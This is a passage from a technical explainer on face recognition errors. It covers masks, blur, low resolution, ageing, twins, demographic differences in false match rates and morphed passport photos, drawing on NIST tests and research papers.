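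If the gate rejects a traveller, they can usually try again, which helps if the first photo caught them blinking or looking away. But if they are wearing a mask and the algorithm handles masks badly, the second attempt will probably fail for the same reason.

Four months later, *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B* (2020), by the same three researchers, added 65 newer algorithms. Some developers had cut their error rates on masked faces by up to a factor of ten, which suggests they had adapted their software, although NIST did not know which algorithms had been designed with masks in mind. The median error rate fell by only about 25%. The best algorithms failed on 2.4% to 5% of masked faces, about as often as the best algorithms of mid-2017 had failed on uncovered ones.

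Error rates have fallen a good deal since. Neurotechnology's *FRTE Face Masks Effects* summarises results from December 2023, in which the best competitor failed on 0.60% of masked faces and 0.13% of uncovered ones. Those figures are for an FMR of one in a million, ten times stricter than in the 2020 reports, so comparing the error rates directly understates the improvement. A mask still multiplied the lowest error rate by between four and five, whereas a 45-degree turn multiplied it by less than two in the 2026 pose test, which used the same kinds of photo.

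All these results come from drawn masks that fit each face neatly and have one plain colour, so the tests don't cover patterned masks, including those made to defeat face recognition. The tests also leave out how masks affect the camera. A black mask can make a camera with automatic exposure brighten the picture until the skin around the eyes is washed out, and some cameras may not focus on a masked face at all. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition up to 96 percent accurate with masks* describes a live test in 2020 in which the camera captured no image in 6% of attempts without a mask and 14% with one. The algorithm failed to find the masked face in only another 1% of cases.

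### Which parts of the face matter most

Ngan and colleagues measured how much the nose matters by moving the top edge of the mask up and down. The table shows how many times higher the median algorithm's FNMR was with a mask than without one.

| What the mask covers | Algorithms from before the pandemic | Algorithms from after mid-March 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Mouth and chin, with the nose free | 10 times | 6 times |
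| Mouth, chin and most of the nose | 25 times | 20 times |
| Everything up to just below the eyes | 36 times | 30 times |

Covering the mouth and chin noticeably reduced accuracy, but covering the nose as well reduced it much more. With the newer algorithms, pulling the mask down to just below the nose would have prevented about two thirds of the failures. NIST included this lower position because staff at a gate could ask travellers to lower their masks for a few seconds.

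Wide masks produced about twice the error rate of rounder ones with older algorithms and one and a half times the rate with newer ones, largely because they cover more of the face. Many algorithms also did worse with black and red masks than with light blue and white ones, and NIST could not explain why. Since a mask's colour carries no information about who is wearing it, this suggests that the mask itself affects the result.

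The best algorithms matched about 95% of people from the eyes, eyebrows and forehead alone, so that region evidently contains most of what they need. NIST's tests don't show whether the algorithms can work without it, because NIST drew no sunglasses and did not test faces with only the eyes covered. Grother used a photo of himself in sunglasses to find himself among 12 million people, and the commercial services in OODFace performed well on faces with digitally added glasses. Neither result gives an error rate for dark glasses at a strict threshold. A mask and sunglasses together would leave very little of the face visible.

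### When both photos show a mask

Airports had a practical reason to compare two masked faces, because a passenger might wear a mask in both the check-in photo and the boarding-gate photo compared with it.

When only one photo showed a mask, the false match rate usually fell by less than a factor of two. When both did, Ngan and colleagues found that most algorithms made 10 to 100 times as many false matches at the same threshold. A gate set for one false match in 100,000 comparisons would then make one in 1,000 to 10,000. Many algorithms also rejected fewer genuine passengers when both photos showed a mask than when only one did.

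The example of Ana and Ben shows the same pattern if the third number stands for a mask instead of a turned head. Ana's score against herself falls when one of the two faces being compared is masked. It recovers when both are masked, but her score against Ben also rises. An operator who looked only at the rejected passengers would conclude that the system worked better with both faces masked, and would miss the large rise in false matches.

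Missing detail probably contributes as well. Two people with similar eyes may differ clearly in the jaw and mouth, but a mask hides the difference. Apple warns that Face ID is more likely to produce a false match for twins and similar-looking siblings, and that using it with a mask raises the chance further.

The rise is avoidable. One algorithm from Idemia and one from the Chinese company Pensees had nearly the same FMR with no masks, one mask or two. Their FNMR was also about the same whether one photo or both showed a mask. In the example, this corresponds to a third number close to zero.

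### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to train on more photos of turned and covered faces. Developers can collect them, paste masks onto existing photos or generate artificial faces at many angles. XAIface's *Progress report on influencing factors and models (v2)*, a survey from a European research project, describes an experiment in which adding generated faces with varied pose, lighting and background to a large set of real photos improved recognition. Such training teaches the network to represent a person's profile, masked and frontal photos similarly, which reduces both missed matches and the similarity that a shared pose or mask creates between photos of different people.

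Artificial photos are only as good as the assumptions behind them. A network trained on flat blue masks drawn by software may still fail on a loose patterned scarf. Adding difficult photos can also reduce accuracy on easier ones, as Saadabadi and colleagues found when they added random misalignments. Operators therefore have to test a new version on ordinary portraits as well as on the difficult photos it is meant to handle.

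Another approach converts the photo to a frontal view before the network computes the embedding. Facebook's 2014 system, DeepFace, located 67 points on the face, fitted them to a generic three-dimensional model and used the model to warp the photo. Warping can move the visible skin into place, but it can't supply the hidden side of the face. A program can fill that in by mirroring the visible half or by generating a plausible one. TP-GAN, which Rui Huang and colleagues published in 2017, generates a complete frontal face. Its training compares the generated face with a real frontal photo, and penalizes the network if the two halves of the generated face differ too much or if a recognition network gives it a different embedding from the real photo.

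The hidden half of such a face is invented. Mirroring would copy a mole onto the wrong cheek and leave out a scar on the far side. A generator fills the gap with features that were common in its training photos, which could make the result resemble somebody else in the gallery. Investigators who compare a candidate with the generated image may mistake an invented detail for evidence, so they need to see the original photo. Systems that use ArcFace and similar methods usually skip this step and rely on varied training photos. This avoids invented details but doesn't recover the missing half.

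For covered faces, developers can make the network rely more on the visible parts. OREO, one of the methods that XAIface describes, uses an attention mechanism to give more weight to regions that help identify the person. The network extracts features from those regions and merges them with features from the whole face into one embedding. It trains on covered and uncovered photos together, so that a covered face should have an embedding close to that of the same person's uncovered face. This can keep the covering from dominating the embedding, but it can't restore a hidden chin. If the attention falls on the covering by mistake, the result may be worse than before.

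Ngan and colleagues sketch a simpler design. The system computes two embeddings from each uncovered photo, one of the whole face and one of the area around the eyes. A mask detector checks each photo, and if either of the two photos being compared shows a mask, the system compares only the eye embeddings. The operator has to store two embeddings for each person and needs a separate threshold for the eye comparison, because less of the face is available to tell people apart. If the detector missed a patterned scarf, the system would compare whole-face embeddings even though part of the face was covered.

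An operator who controls enrolment can take several photos of each person, which avoids inventing missing detail. In NIST's 2019 tests, enrolling more than one mugshot per person cut miss rates by as much as half. Those were mostly frontal photos from different dates, so the result doesn't show how much photos from different angles would help with turned heads. Some algorithms also returned more false positives when each person had several photos. NIST still recommends collecting non-frontal views to help the people who review the results, partly because these views often show the ear.

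## Blur, low resolution and noise

Blur, low resolution and noise obscure fine detail across the whole face, whereas a mask hides only part of it. Blur, which comes from movement or a badly focused lens, mixes each pixel with its neighbours. Low resolution usually comes from distance. A distant face covers too few pixels to record fine detail, and enlarging the crop to 112 × 112 pixels adds no information. Noise, which is common in dim light, randomly changes pixel values.

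Poor images cause both missed matches and false matches. Blur can move a photo's embedding so far from those of the same person's other photos that the pair scores below the threshold, and the system misses the match. It can also move the embeddings of different people's photos close enough together to score above the threshold, which produces a false match.

### Where unrecognisable faces end up

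In *Harnessing Unrecognizable Faces for Improving Face Recognition*, Deng, Xiong and colleagues (2021) found that blurred photos of different people gather in one place, rather than each drifting towards the nearest other person. They took photos of eight celebrities and made them steadily worse with blur and coverings. The embeddings left their eight separate clusters and collected in a ninth, some distance from all the others. (Siqi Deng of Amazon led this work; Jiankang Deng led the work on ArcFace.)

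A two-dimensional plot of 512-dimensional vectors can mislead, so the researchers also ran a clustering program on the embeddings of 10,000 faces, after damaging a tenth of them with a random mix of blur, low resolution, distortion and coverings. One cluster of unrecognisable faces was more than a hundred times larger than any other, partly because they had damaged about a thousand photos. Surprisingly, the program grouped faces with different types of damage together, whereas poor photos of everyday objects usually separate by type, such as blurred or covered. Faces cropped from real crowd photos produced the same kind of mixed cluster.

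Nobody has settled why this happens. Deng and colleagues suggest that telling faces apart depends on very small differences, and that heavy damage changes the image far more than those differences do. They saw similar clusters in networks that match whole bodies between cameras and in networks that match clothing. The finding also fits the fact that training does little to determine where a network places photos unlike the ones it was trained on.

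Many faces from ordinary surveillance lie close to this cluster. Chai, Ng and colleagues (2023), in *Recognizability Embedding Enhancement for Very Low-Resolution Face Recognition and Quality Estimation*, measured how far the small faces in TinyFace lay from its centre. The distribution of distances had two peaks, one for faces well away from the cluster and one for faces right beside it. People also find the faces beside the cluster hard to recognise.

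### A score for recognisability

Deng and colleagues use the distance from the cluster as a measure of whether a face is recognisable:

e = 1 − ⟨c, f⟩

f is the photo's embedding and c is the average embedding of the unrecognisable faces, both rescaled to length 1. The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which for vectors of length 1 is the cosine similarity. A photo whose embedding matches c has e = 0, and one whose embedding is at right angles to c has e = 1. In Deng and colleagues' examples, clear faces score above 0.95 and noticeably poor ones between 0.7 and 0.8. People also struggle to recognise faces that score below 0.60, the cut-off the team chose.

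Ana and Ben from the previous section illustrate this, with the third number now standing for loss of detail and the centre of the cluster at (0, 0, 1). When both photos are sharp, Ana's embedding is (1, 0, 0) and Ben's is (0, 1, 0). Blur moves some of each vector's length into the third number.

| Ana's photo | Embedding | e | Score against her own sharp photo | Score against an equally blurred photo of Ben |
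|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | (1, 0, 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Slightly blurred | (0.96, 0, 0.28) | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.08 |
| Moderately blurred | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| Heavily blurred | (0.28, 0, 0.96) | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.92 |

For the heavily blurred photo, e is 1 − 0.96 = 0.04. With a threshold of 0.50, a system would fail to match that photo with Ana and would match it with a blurred photo of Ben. If Ben's photo were sharp, Ana's photo would score 0 against it, no matter how blurred hers was.

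With the cut-off, the system returns "unsure" whenever either photo has an e below 0.60. In the example, this prevents the false match but also discards the moderately blurred photo, which would have matched Ana correctly.

In their test on single images from IJB-C, Deng and colleagues counted every "unsure" as "different people", so each genuine pair they set aside became a miss. Misses still fell by 58% at an FMR of one in 100,000, probably because poor images had produced many of the highest scores between strangers. Without those images, a lower threshold gave the same FMR, and more of the genuine pairs with good images passed. This is some of the best evidence that poor images cause false matches.

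The score also helps with video. If a system averages the embeddings from all the frames of one person, the blurred frames shift the average towards the cluster. Weighting each frame according to its e cut the errors on sets of images by 24% at the same FMR.

### Do poor images cause false matches?

Grother, too, names low quality as a possible cause of false positives. One of his slides, labelled with image sizes of 32 × 24 and 142 × 142 pixels, shows a high score for a comparison between different people, and the next shows a raised false match rate (FMR) at a given threshold. He gives no figures for the size of the effect, and it is unclear from the labels whether he considers both images poor. He advises keeping low-quality images out of the network altogether.

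In *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification*, Bhatta, Pangelinan and colleagues (2023) ran searches on mugshots of about 26,000 people. They used each person's latest photo as the probe and the older ones as the gallery, and blurred or shrank only the probe. With the sharpest probes, ArcFace hardly ever ranked the wrong person first. For women, it did so in more than 1% of searches with the heaviest blur and more than 10% with probes of 28 × 28 pixels. The gap between men and women was much wider than the gap between Black and white people of the same sex. These figures probably understate the software's error rates, because Bhatta and colleagues aligned the faces before blurring or shrinking them.

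Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2025), in *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*, seem to have found the opposite. They generated artificial faces, put 167 of them in a gallery, and searched it with 167 probes, about half of which showed faces that were not there. They repeated this 256 times, changing the contrast, brightness, sharpness, pose or resolution of the probes. False positives were most common when the probes were close to their original quality. Missed matches rose as quality fell, most of all with blur and low resolution. (Their discussion section contradicts their results and describes both errors as rising.)

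The two studies differ in their thresholds, their galleries and the pairs of images they compared, and any of these could explain the disagreement.

These two studies appear to conflict mostly because only one used a threshold. Bhatta and colleagues used none and counted how often the top candidate was the wrong person. Suppose the right person scores 0.80 and the most similar stranger scores 0.35. If blur lowers the right person's score to 0.30 and leaves the stranger's unchanged, the stranger ranks first, but a system with a threshold of 0.40 would return nobody. This is close to what happened in the experiment, where the scores of strangers hardly changed and the scores of the right people fell. Cuellar and colleagues used a fixed threshold, so the same fall in scores caused missed matches.

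Gallery size does little to explain why the number of false positives falls as the probe gets worse, because a larger gallery gives more chances of a false match at every level of quality. The kind of faces in the gallery may matter more. Cuellar and colleagues used a generator setting that pulls faces towards the average, so their sharp faces were probably more alike than those of real people. That would raise the number of false positives for sharp probes and make the fall look steeper.

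Real faces show a similar fall, however. In *Improving Low-Resolution Face Recognition under Limited Data* (2026), Luevano, Öztürk and colleagues fixed a network's threshold and then reduced the probes to 28 × 28 pixels. The FMR fell from 0.74% to 0.33% for pairs of African faces, and also fell for Asian, Caucasian and Indian faces. Each group had about 3,000 pairs, so these rates represent small numbers of errors. At 56 × 56 pixels there was no clear trend.

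The remaining difference is in the pairs. All three experiments degraded only the probe and kept the gallery sharp, as in the example where a blurred photo of Ana never resembles a sharp photo of Ben. IJB-C contains many poor images, so Deng and colleagues could have compared pairs in which both photos were bad. The table compares the studies.

| Study | Poor images | Threshold | Result for strangers |
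|---|---|---|---|
| Bhatta and colleagues | Probe only | None | Scores barely changed, but more strangers came first |
| Cuellar and colleagues | Probe only | Fixed | False positives mostly fell |
| Luevano and colleagues | Probe only | Fixed | FMR fell at 28 × 28 pixels |
| Deng and colleagues | Either or both | Set for a fixed FMR | Setting poor images aside allowed far fewer misses |

The pattern matches NIST's results for masks, where false matches rose sharply only when both photos showed a mask. It is still an inference, because none of these studies counted false matches with one photo degraded and then with both, using the same faces and threshold. Luevano and colleagues did compare the two arrangements, but they reported overall accuracy, which combines false matches with missed matches. The pattern also has exceptions, since Cuellar and colleagues found that very low contrast or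 high brightness in the probe alone could produce many false positives.

If the pattern holds, a blurred photo at a border gate should mostly lead to a rejection, because the passport photo on file is sharp. False matches are a greater risk when police compare two stills from street cameras, or put a poor still on a watchlist and compare passers-by with it. A search that always returns a list of candidates will return strangers for a poor probe even if their scores haven't risen.

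### Which kinds of damage matter most

The table gives results for the 19 open models in OODFace on pairs from LFW, averaged over the five severity levels. On clean photos, the models classified between 98.2% and 99.8% of pairs correctly.

| Corruption | Lowest accuracy | Median | Highest accuracy | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 95.4% | 98.9% | 99.5% | ElasticFace |
| Pixelation | 94.4% | 98.6% | 99.8% | AdaFace |
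| Motion blur | 87.7% | 93.7% | 96.4% | FaceNet |
| Fog | 83.6% | 89.7% | 93.4% | ElasticFace |
| Low contrast | 83.8% | 89.2% | 99.1% | AdaFace |
| Defocus blur | 79.7% | 87.3% | 94.3% | FaceNet |
| Gaussian noise | 73.1% | 84.1% | 93.2% | ArcFace |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 59.5% | 70.7% | 88.9% | ArcFace |

Noise did the most harm. Kang and colleagues suggest that this is because the networks depend heavily on fine texture, which noise obscures, and because the usual training photos contain little noise. Pixelation did very little harm, but even its most severe level kept a quarter of the original width and height, so the faces were still much larger than those in TinyFace. Kang and colleagues call the loss from defocus blur negligible for most models, which is hard to reconcile with their own figures of 80% to 94%.

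No model was best on every corruption. FaceNet, the oldest of the well-known networks in the test, performed best on both kinds of blur. ArcFace was best on noise, and AdaFace on low contrast. MobileFace, a network for phones with 1.2 million parameters, averaged 91.5% over all 20 corruptions, slightly better than a ResNet50 with 40 million.

According to Kang and colleagues, a model's accuracy on clean photos predicts how well it copes with changes in appearance, such as ageing, expression and make-up, but not how well it copes with corruption. Their figures fully support only the claim about appearance. Across the 19 models, the correlation between clean accuracy and accuracy after changes in appearance is about 0.98, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. For corruption, the correlation is about 0.77, which is weaker but still substantial. It drops to about 0.6 when two models that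 were poor at everything are excluded.

Accuracy on clean photos helps to weed out bad models but is a poor way to choose between good ones. TopoFR beat ArcFace on clean photos, by 99.8% to 99.5%, but averaged 92.5% on corrupted ones, compared with 95.2% for ArcFace. A likely reason that corruption differs in this respect from changes in age or expression is that ordinary training photos show people of many ages and expressions, so a network that does well on them has already learned to handle such variation.

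### Training that takes quality into account

ArcFace applies the same margin to every training photo. If a photo is too blurred to show who it is, the loss stays high and training keeps pulling the photo's embedding towards the correct class centre. The network can then lower the loss only by relying on incidental details, such as the background or the colour of a coat.

AdaFace, which Minchul Kim, Anil Jain and Xiaoming Liu published in 2022, adjusts the margin to the quality of the photo. It needs no quality labels. A clear face tends to produce a longer embedding than a poor one before the rescaling to length 1, so AdaFace uses that length as an estimate:

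q = h · (‖z‖ − μ) / σ, limited to the range from −1 to 1

Here ‖z‖ is the length of the embedding, and μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the lengths in recent batches. The constant h is usually 0.33. In ArcFace's loss, the term for the right person contains cos(θ + m). AdaFace replaces this with:

cos(θ − m · q) − m · (1 + q)

The usual value of m is 0.4 radians, or about 23 degrees. For a very poor photo, q is −1 and the expression becomes cos(θ + m), as in ArcFace. For a very clear photo, q is 1 and the expression becomes cos(θ − m) − 2m.

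This affects how strongly training pulls a photo towards its own centre. The pull is proportional to (1 − P) · sin(θ − m · q) / sin θ, where P is the probability that the network assigns to the right person and θ is the photo's angle from its centre. For a poor photo, the fraction is 1.60 at 30 degrees and 0.99 at 80 degrees. For a clear photo, it is 0.25 at 30 degrees and 0.85 at 80. The fraction therefore gives more weight to clear photos far from their centre, which the network can still learn from, and to poor photos near their centre, because a poor photo far away may be beyond recognition.

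In OODFace, AdaFace had the highest average on corrupted photos, 95.2%. A version of ArcFace with the same architecture averaged 93.3%, although the two models may have been trained on different photos. More than half of AdaFace's lead came from two corruptions, salt-and-pepper noise and low contrast, and the models were almost level on Gaussian noise. In searches with poor probes, Bhatta and colleagues found that the correct people's scores fell with AdaFace much as they did with ArcFace. The same happened with MagFace, which also takes image quality into account.

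Chai and colleagues work directly on the cluster. Their training penalises a photo that lies close to the unrecognisable faces, and so pushes it away from them. They also train part of the network to imitate a simple subtraction:

v′ = v − ⟨v, c⟩ c

This removes the part of an embedding v that points towards c, the centre of the cluster. Ana's heavily blurred photo, (0.28, 0, 0.96), becomes (0.28, 0, 0), which is identical to her sharp one after rescaling to length 1. Real embeddings will not recover as well, because what remains after the subtraction is short and may be mostly noise, which rescaling also enlarges. Chai and colleagues report that the method outperformed earlier ones on three collections of low-resolution faces. The risk of pushing every poor photo away from the cluster is that an unrecognisable one has to land near some person's embeddings.

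The simplest approach is to shrink ordinary training photos, enlarge them again and train on the result. Luevano and colleagues did this with a network small enough for phones and cameras. Training on faces reduced to 56 × 56 pixels raised the share of TinyFace searches that put the right person first from 59.7% to 61.4%, and also improved results on ordinary photos. Training on faces reduced to 28 × 28 pixels lowered the share to 57.2%, even though that size had worked best on artificially shrunken test photos. Shrinking a sharp portrait does not reproduce the blur, noise and compression of a real distant face, so tuning a system only on shrunken portraits can make it worse in use.

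They also trained a version that takes 32 × 32 images directly, using simulated blur, noise and compression. It matched the 61.4% on TinyFace, but its accuracy on clean LFW photos fell from 99.5% to 93.5%.

### Restoring lost detail

Another option is to repair the image before recognition. Restoration programs can turn a blurry face into a sharp, convincing one, but they can't recover detail the camera failed to record. Suppose a camera averages each block of four pixels into one. A block with the values 10, 30, 10 and 30 becomes 20, and so does a block of four 20s. The first might be the edge of a scar and the second smooth skin. A restoration program can only estimate the missing detail from the faces it was trained on, as do programs that fill in the hidden half of a turned face.

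Kang and colleagues tested three such programs, GFPGAN, CodeFormer and DiffBIR, on the corrupted photos. All three helped greatly with salt-and-pepper noise, which leaves undamaged pixels between the specks that still show much of the face. GFPGAN raised the accuracy of the 19 models on these photos by an average of 21 percentage points. All three programs lowered average accuracy on photos with defocus blur, by 1 to 8 points, and DiffBIR lowered it by 11 points on low-contrast photos.

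Restoration mostly helped the weak models. SphereFace gained 8 points on average from GFPGAN, and ArcFace's score did not change. AdaFace lost 2 to 6 points depending on the restoration program, and 11 to 19 on defocused photos. A network that can already use the faint detail in a blurred photo does worse when a program overwrites it.

A developer can try to prevent this by training the restorer to preserve identity. Luevano and colleagues built one that enlarges a 32 × 32 face to 112 × 112, and trained it to minimise:

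L = D + λ · (1 − cos(φ(r), φ(x)))

D is the pixel difference between the restored face r and the true sharp face x. The function φ gives a face's embedding from a face recognition network, so the second term penalises a restored face whose embedding differs from that of x. The constant λ sets the weight of this term. Some versions add an adapter, a stage that adjusts the enlarged image to suit the recognition network. The table shows how often the right person ranked first on TinyFace.

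| Treatment of the photo | Small network | Larger network |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary enlargement | 59.7% | 71.1% |
| Learned restoration | 44.0% | 52.2% |
| Learned restoration and adapter | not tested | 64.0% to 64.7% |

The restored faces looked plausible and close to the originals when the photos had been artificially shrunk, but on real small faces, enlarging the image worked better than restoring it every time. Luevano and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a restoration step first compare it with no restoration, using real low-quality images.

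A reviewer may mistake details invented during restoration for evidence, as with artificially turned faces. A restored face could also pass a quality check that would have rejected the original.

### How well people recognise small faces

A person often makes the final decision about a poor image, for instance when an investigator reviews the candidates from a search. Merino, Pangelinan and colleagues (2025), in *Peepers & Pixels*, measured how few pixels people need to compare faces. They showed 320 pairs of men's mugshots to 100 students and university staff with no training in the task. One photo in each pair was sharp, with about 100 pixels between the pupils. They shrank the other until 5 to 30 pixels separated the pupils, then enlarged it to the same size on the screen. Participants had 15 seconds per pair to decide whether the photos showed the same man. ArcFace compared the same pairs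 at a threshold set for an FMR of one in 10,000.

| Pixels between the pupils | People correct | Average certainty | ArcFace correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 66.2% | 79.3% | 96.9% |
| 20 | 63.5% | 78.5% | 98.4% |
| 15 | 58.3% | 78.0% | 100% |
| 10 | 50.7% | 77.0% | 95.3% |
| 5 | 35.9% | 70.7% | 26.6% |

The participants' confidence fell much less than their accuracy. At 10 pixels they were right about half the time but nearly as confident as at 30 pixels.

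Resolution alone does not explain the 66% score at 30 pixels. Merino and colleagues chose pairs that ArcFace found difficult, including different people who looked alike and photos of the same man that looked different, and they had no sharp pairs for comparison. Untrained people also scored 66% in an earlier test with good photos taken under less controlled conditions. The fall in scores from 30 pixels to 10 is more useful for judging the effect of resolution.

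The score of 35.9% at 5 pixels is below chance, but it apparently counts "unsure" answers as wrong. The certainty figure implies that at most 29% of answers were "unsure". Excluding those, people were right at most 51% of the time, so at that size they were at best about as accurate as guessing.

Training helps people compare faces, but only up to a point. Merino and colleagues cite an experiment by Norell and colleagues in which forensic examiners compared studio portraits with surveillance images. The examiners were right in 94% to 99% of cases with the best images, but in only 45% to 54% with the worst.

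At 5 pixels, ArcFace accepted 21 of the 32 pairs of different men and only 6 of the 32 pairs of the same man. It was therefore right on 17 of the 64 pairs, when guessing would have got about 32. A quirk of these few pairs or a scoring mistake seems at least as likely as a real effect, and a drift towards the cluster would not explain why strangers matched more often than the same man did. If the effect is real, a single very poor photo can cause false matches even against a sharp one, contrary to what the studies of blurred and shrunken probes suggest, and those studies used far more pairs.

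## Ageing, look-alikes and morphed photos

Even a sharp, frontal, well-lit photo can fail to match its owner if it is old. Faces change with age, so the similarity score between two photos of the same person falls as the time between them grows. An operator can lower the match threshold so that older photos still match, but this also lets other people match, beginning with those who look most like the owner.

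When the match score is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, the threshold sets the largest angle that counts as a match. A threshold of 0.60, for instance, accepts any live photo within about 53 degrees of the reference photo. The angles in this example are invented, and each row shows a person at a border gate with Ana's passport.

| Person at the gate | Angle | Score | Threshold 0.40 | Threshold 0.60 | Threshold 0.90 |
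|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, one year after the passport photo | 25° | 0.91 | match | match | match |
| Ana, ten years after it | 50° | 0.64 | match | match | no match (wrong) |
| Ana at 23, with a photo from age 13 | 65° | 0.42 | match | no match (wrong) | no match (wrong) |
| Ana's sister | 55° | 0.57 | match (wrong) | no match | no match |
| Ana's identical twin | 30° | 0.87 | match (wrong) | match (wrong) | no match |

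At a threshold of 0.40, the gate admits Ana in all three cases, and it also admits her sister and her twin. Only the 0.90 threshold keeps the twin out, but the gate would then start rejecting Ana years before her passport expired.

### Miss rates after ten years

According to Deb (2017) in *Face Recognition Performance*, the primary concern with ageing is that similarity scores between photos of the same person fall over time, which leads to missed matches. How fast the scores fall depends on the person's age in the first photo.

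Grother presents tests in which NIST searched a gallery of 1.6 million people 3.8 million times, using photos taken 10 to 15 years after the ones on file. A Clearview AI algorithm from February 2024 made the most errors on people enrolled as young teenagers. After ten years it missed 15.5% of the females and 22.3% of the males. It was most accurate for people aged 30 to 60. Men were easier to recognise than women except in the teenage years, probably because boys' faces change more during puberty. A Panasonic algorithm from August 2023 also made more errors on teenagers, and its error rates rose slowly as the gap between photos grew from 10 to 15 years.

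Results for another algorithm, trueface_000, show how many of these misses come from the threshold. NIST set the threshold so that 0.1% of searches for men aged 30 to 45 who were not in the gallery returned a candidate. The table covers people enrolled at ages 21 to 30.

| Miss rate | Women, 10 years | Women, 15 years | Men, 10 years | Men, 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right person not ranked first, no threshold | 2.1% | 2.9% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
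| Right person not returned, with threshold | 7.7% | 11.3% | 4.9% | 7.7% |

After ten years, at least 5.6 of the 7.7 percentage points for women come from searches that ranked the right person first among 1.6 million people, but with a score below the threshold. A lower threshold would recover those matches but also return more strangers.

A newer reference photo avoids the trade-off, which is partly why many countries issue children's passports for five years instead of ten. Babies would need new photos far more often, because searches for them fail even with photos taken less than 120 days apart, as Grother (2025) notes in *Biometrics for Digital Identity*.

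### Where twins score

Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2022), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 9a*, tested algorithms on 5,938 photos of 698 pairs of twins, most from festivals for twins and the rest from immigration records. They set each algorithm's threshold to give one false match in 10,000 comparisons between ordinary people of the same sex.

At that threshold, five of the most accurate algorithms (two from SenseTime and one each from Paravision, PSL and Idemia) falsely matched more than 99% of identical twins. Fraternal twins share only about half their genes, but the algorithms still falsely matched 78% to 85% of same-sex pairs and 3% to 16% of different-sex pairs. The few identical twins they told apart included some with different face shapes and some wearing hats.

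Identical twins scored about as high as two mugshots of the same person. This may be partly because the festival photos of each pair were taken on the same day, whereas mugshots of one person usually come from different dates. But same-sex twins also scored above the threshold in the lower-quality immigration photos. Scores fell somewhat with age but stayed above the threshold for older twins.

Hanaoka and colleagues conclude that raising the threshold far enough to reject twins would make the systems useless for everyone else. Algorithms that made fewer errors on mugshots were no better at separating same-sex twins, and the few that rarely matched identical twins also failed to match different photos of the same person.

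Researchers have suggested using skin texture, such as the pattern of pores, which an algorithm patented in 2004 used to tell twins apart. This method needs at least 120 pixels between the eyes. Most passport-style portraits have that resolution but lose it when the software shrinks them for the network.

National identity systems regularly have to deal with twins because they search for people who have enrolled twice, and any pair of twins can look like one person with two records. Grother lists twins and other family members as obstacles to this check. In 2022, about 3% of babies born in the United States were twins, triplets or other multiples. At a border gate, a twin is a problem only if they try to use the other's passport.

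### Different false match rates at one threshold

Strangers can also look alike enough to match, and this happens more often in some groups than in others. The opening section's FMRs for men from Eastern Europe and West Africa are for the algorithm Innovatrics 011. Grother also gives the algorithm's FMRs for men aged 20 to 35 from other countries, all at the same threshold.

| Both men born in | False match rate |
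|---|---|
| Poland | 1 in 24,000 |
| India | 1 in 3,700 |
| Mexico | 1 in 2,600 |
| Vietnam | 1 in 1,600 |
| Ghana | 1 in 1,550 |

When one man came from Poland and the other from Ghana, the FMR was no more than about one in a million. Pairing people at random worldwide would therefore give a much lower FMR than the table shows. But an impostor is likely to borrow a passport from someone similar, so the rates in the table are closer to the real risk.

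False match rates also vary with sex and age. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026) averages NIST's results for the ten best algorithms. False matches were about 23 times as common for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans, 4.6 times as common for women as for men, and 2.9 times as common for people over 65 as for people aged 20 to 35. The top algorithm of March 2025, which the report does not name, had a false match rate of about one in 15,000 for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 and about one in 50 for West African women over 65.

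The most extreme ratios are the least certain, because narrow groups have fewer photos. Wrong labels can also inflate them. If an official files photos of one person under two names, a correct match between the two records counts as a false one, and such mistakes may be more common in some countries' records. Cameras and lighting also differ between countries. Brendan Klare, the chief scientist of a face recognition company, told the Federation that the difference between racial groups in practice is a factor of about 1.5. He has a commercial interest in the answer, and the report cites only a personal communication. But the differences are unlikely to be just noise. In 2019 NIST tested nearly 200 algorithms on more than 18 million images and found demographic differences in accuracy in most of the algorithms, according to its *Face Technology Evaluations*.

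Missed matches vary much less between groups than false matches do. A higher threshold would reduce false matches among West African women, but it would also reject more genuine travellers from every group, especially those with old photos. Separate thresholds would avoid some of these rejections, but a gate would then have to treat travellers differently by sex, age and origin, and a street camera would have to estimate all three from the face.

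The usual explanation is that the training data is unbalanced. A network that trains on few people from one group may place their embeddings close together. Some evidence supports this. A 2011 study found that Western algorithms did better on Caucasian faces than on East Asian ones, while East Asian algorithms did the reverse.

Balancing a training set takes more than equal numbers from each group. BUPT-Balancedface has equal numbers of images of African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian faces, but later analysis found that the Asian and Indian faces were consistently larger in the frame. The categories are also crude, since "Asian" could cover one group or dozens. The Federation describes the evidence on how much balance matters as conflicting, and expects better data to reduce the differences between groups but not remove them. Since 2018, some suppliers have substantially reduced these differences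 in successive software versions, while others have let them grow, which suggests that design choices matter. The Federation also recommends rules on how people use the results, because an error does most harm when somebody acts on it without other evidence. The effect grows in searches, which compare one probe image with the faces of thousands or millions of strangers.

### One photo that matches two people

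A morph is a photo blended from two people's faces, and it exploits the same tolerance that lets an old passport photo match its owner. Suppose the embeddings of Ana and Ben are θ degrees apart and the embedding of their morph lies exactly halfway between them. Its score against each of them is:

cos(θ / 2) = √((1 + cos θ) / 2)

The embeddings of two strangers' photos are typically about 90 degrees apart, so the photos score close to 0 against each other. The morph is 45 degrees from each and scores 0.71 against both. If Ana chose a partner only 60 degrees away, the morph would be 30 degrees from each and score 0.87 against both.

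Ana's live photo at the gate will also differ from the photo she used for the morph. If their embeddings are 30 degrees apart, in a direction unrelated to Ben, the live photo scores 0.87 × 0.71 = 0.61 against the morph. A gate with a threshold of 0.60 would let her through, and Ben too under the same conditions. A threshold above 0.71 would prevent any single embedding from matching two people whose embeddings are at right angles, but it would also reject Ana with her own ten-year-old passport, which scored 0.64.

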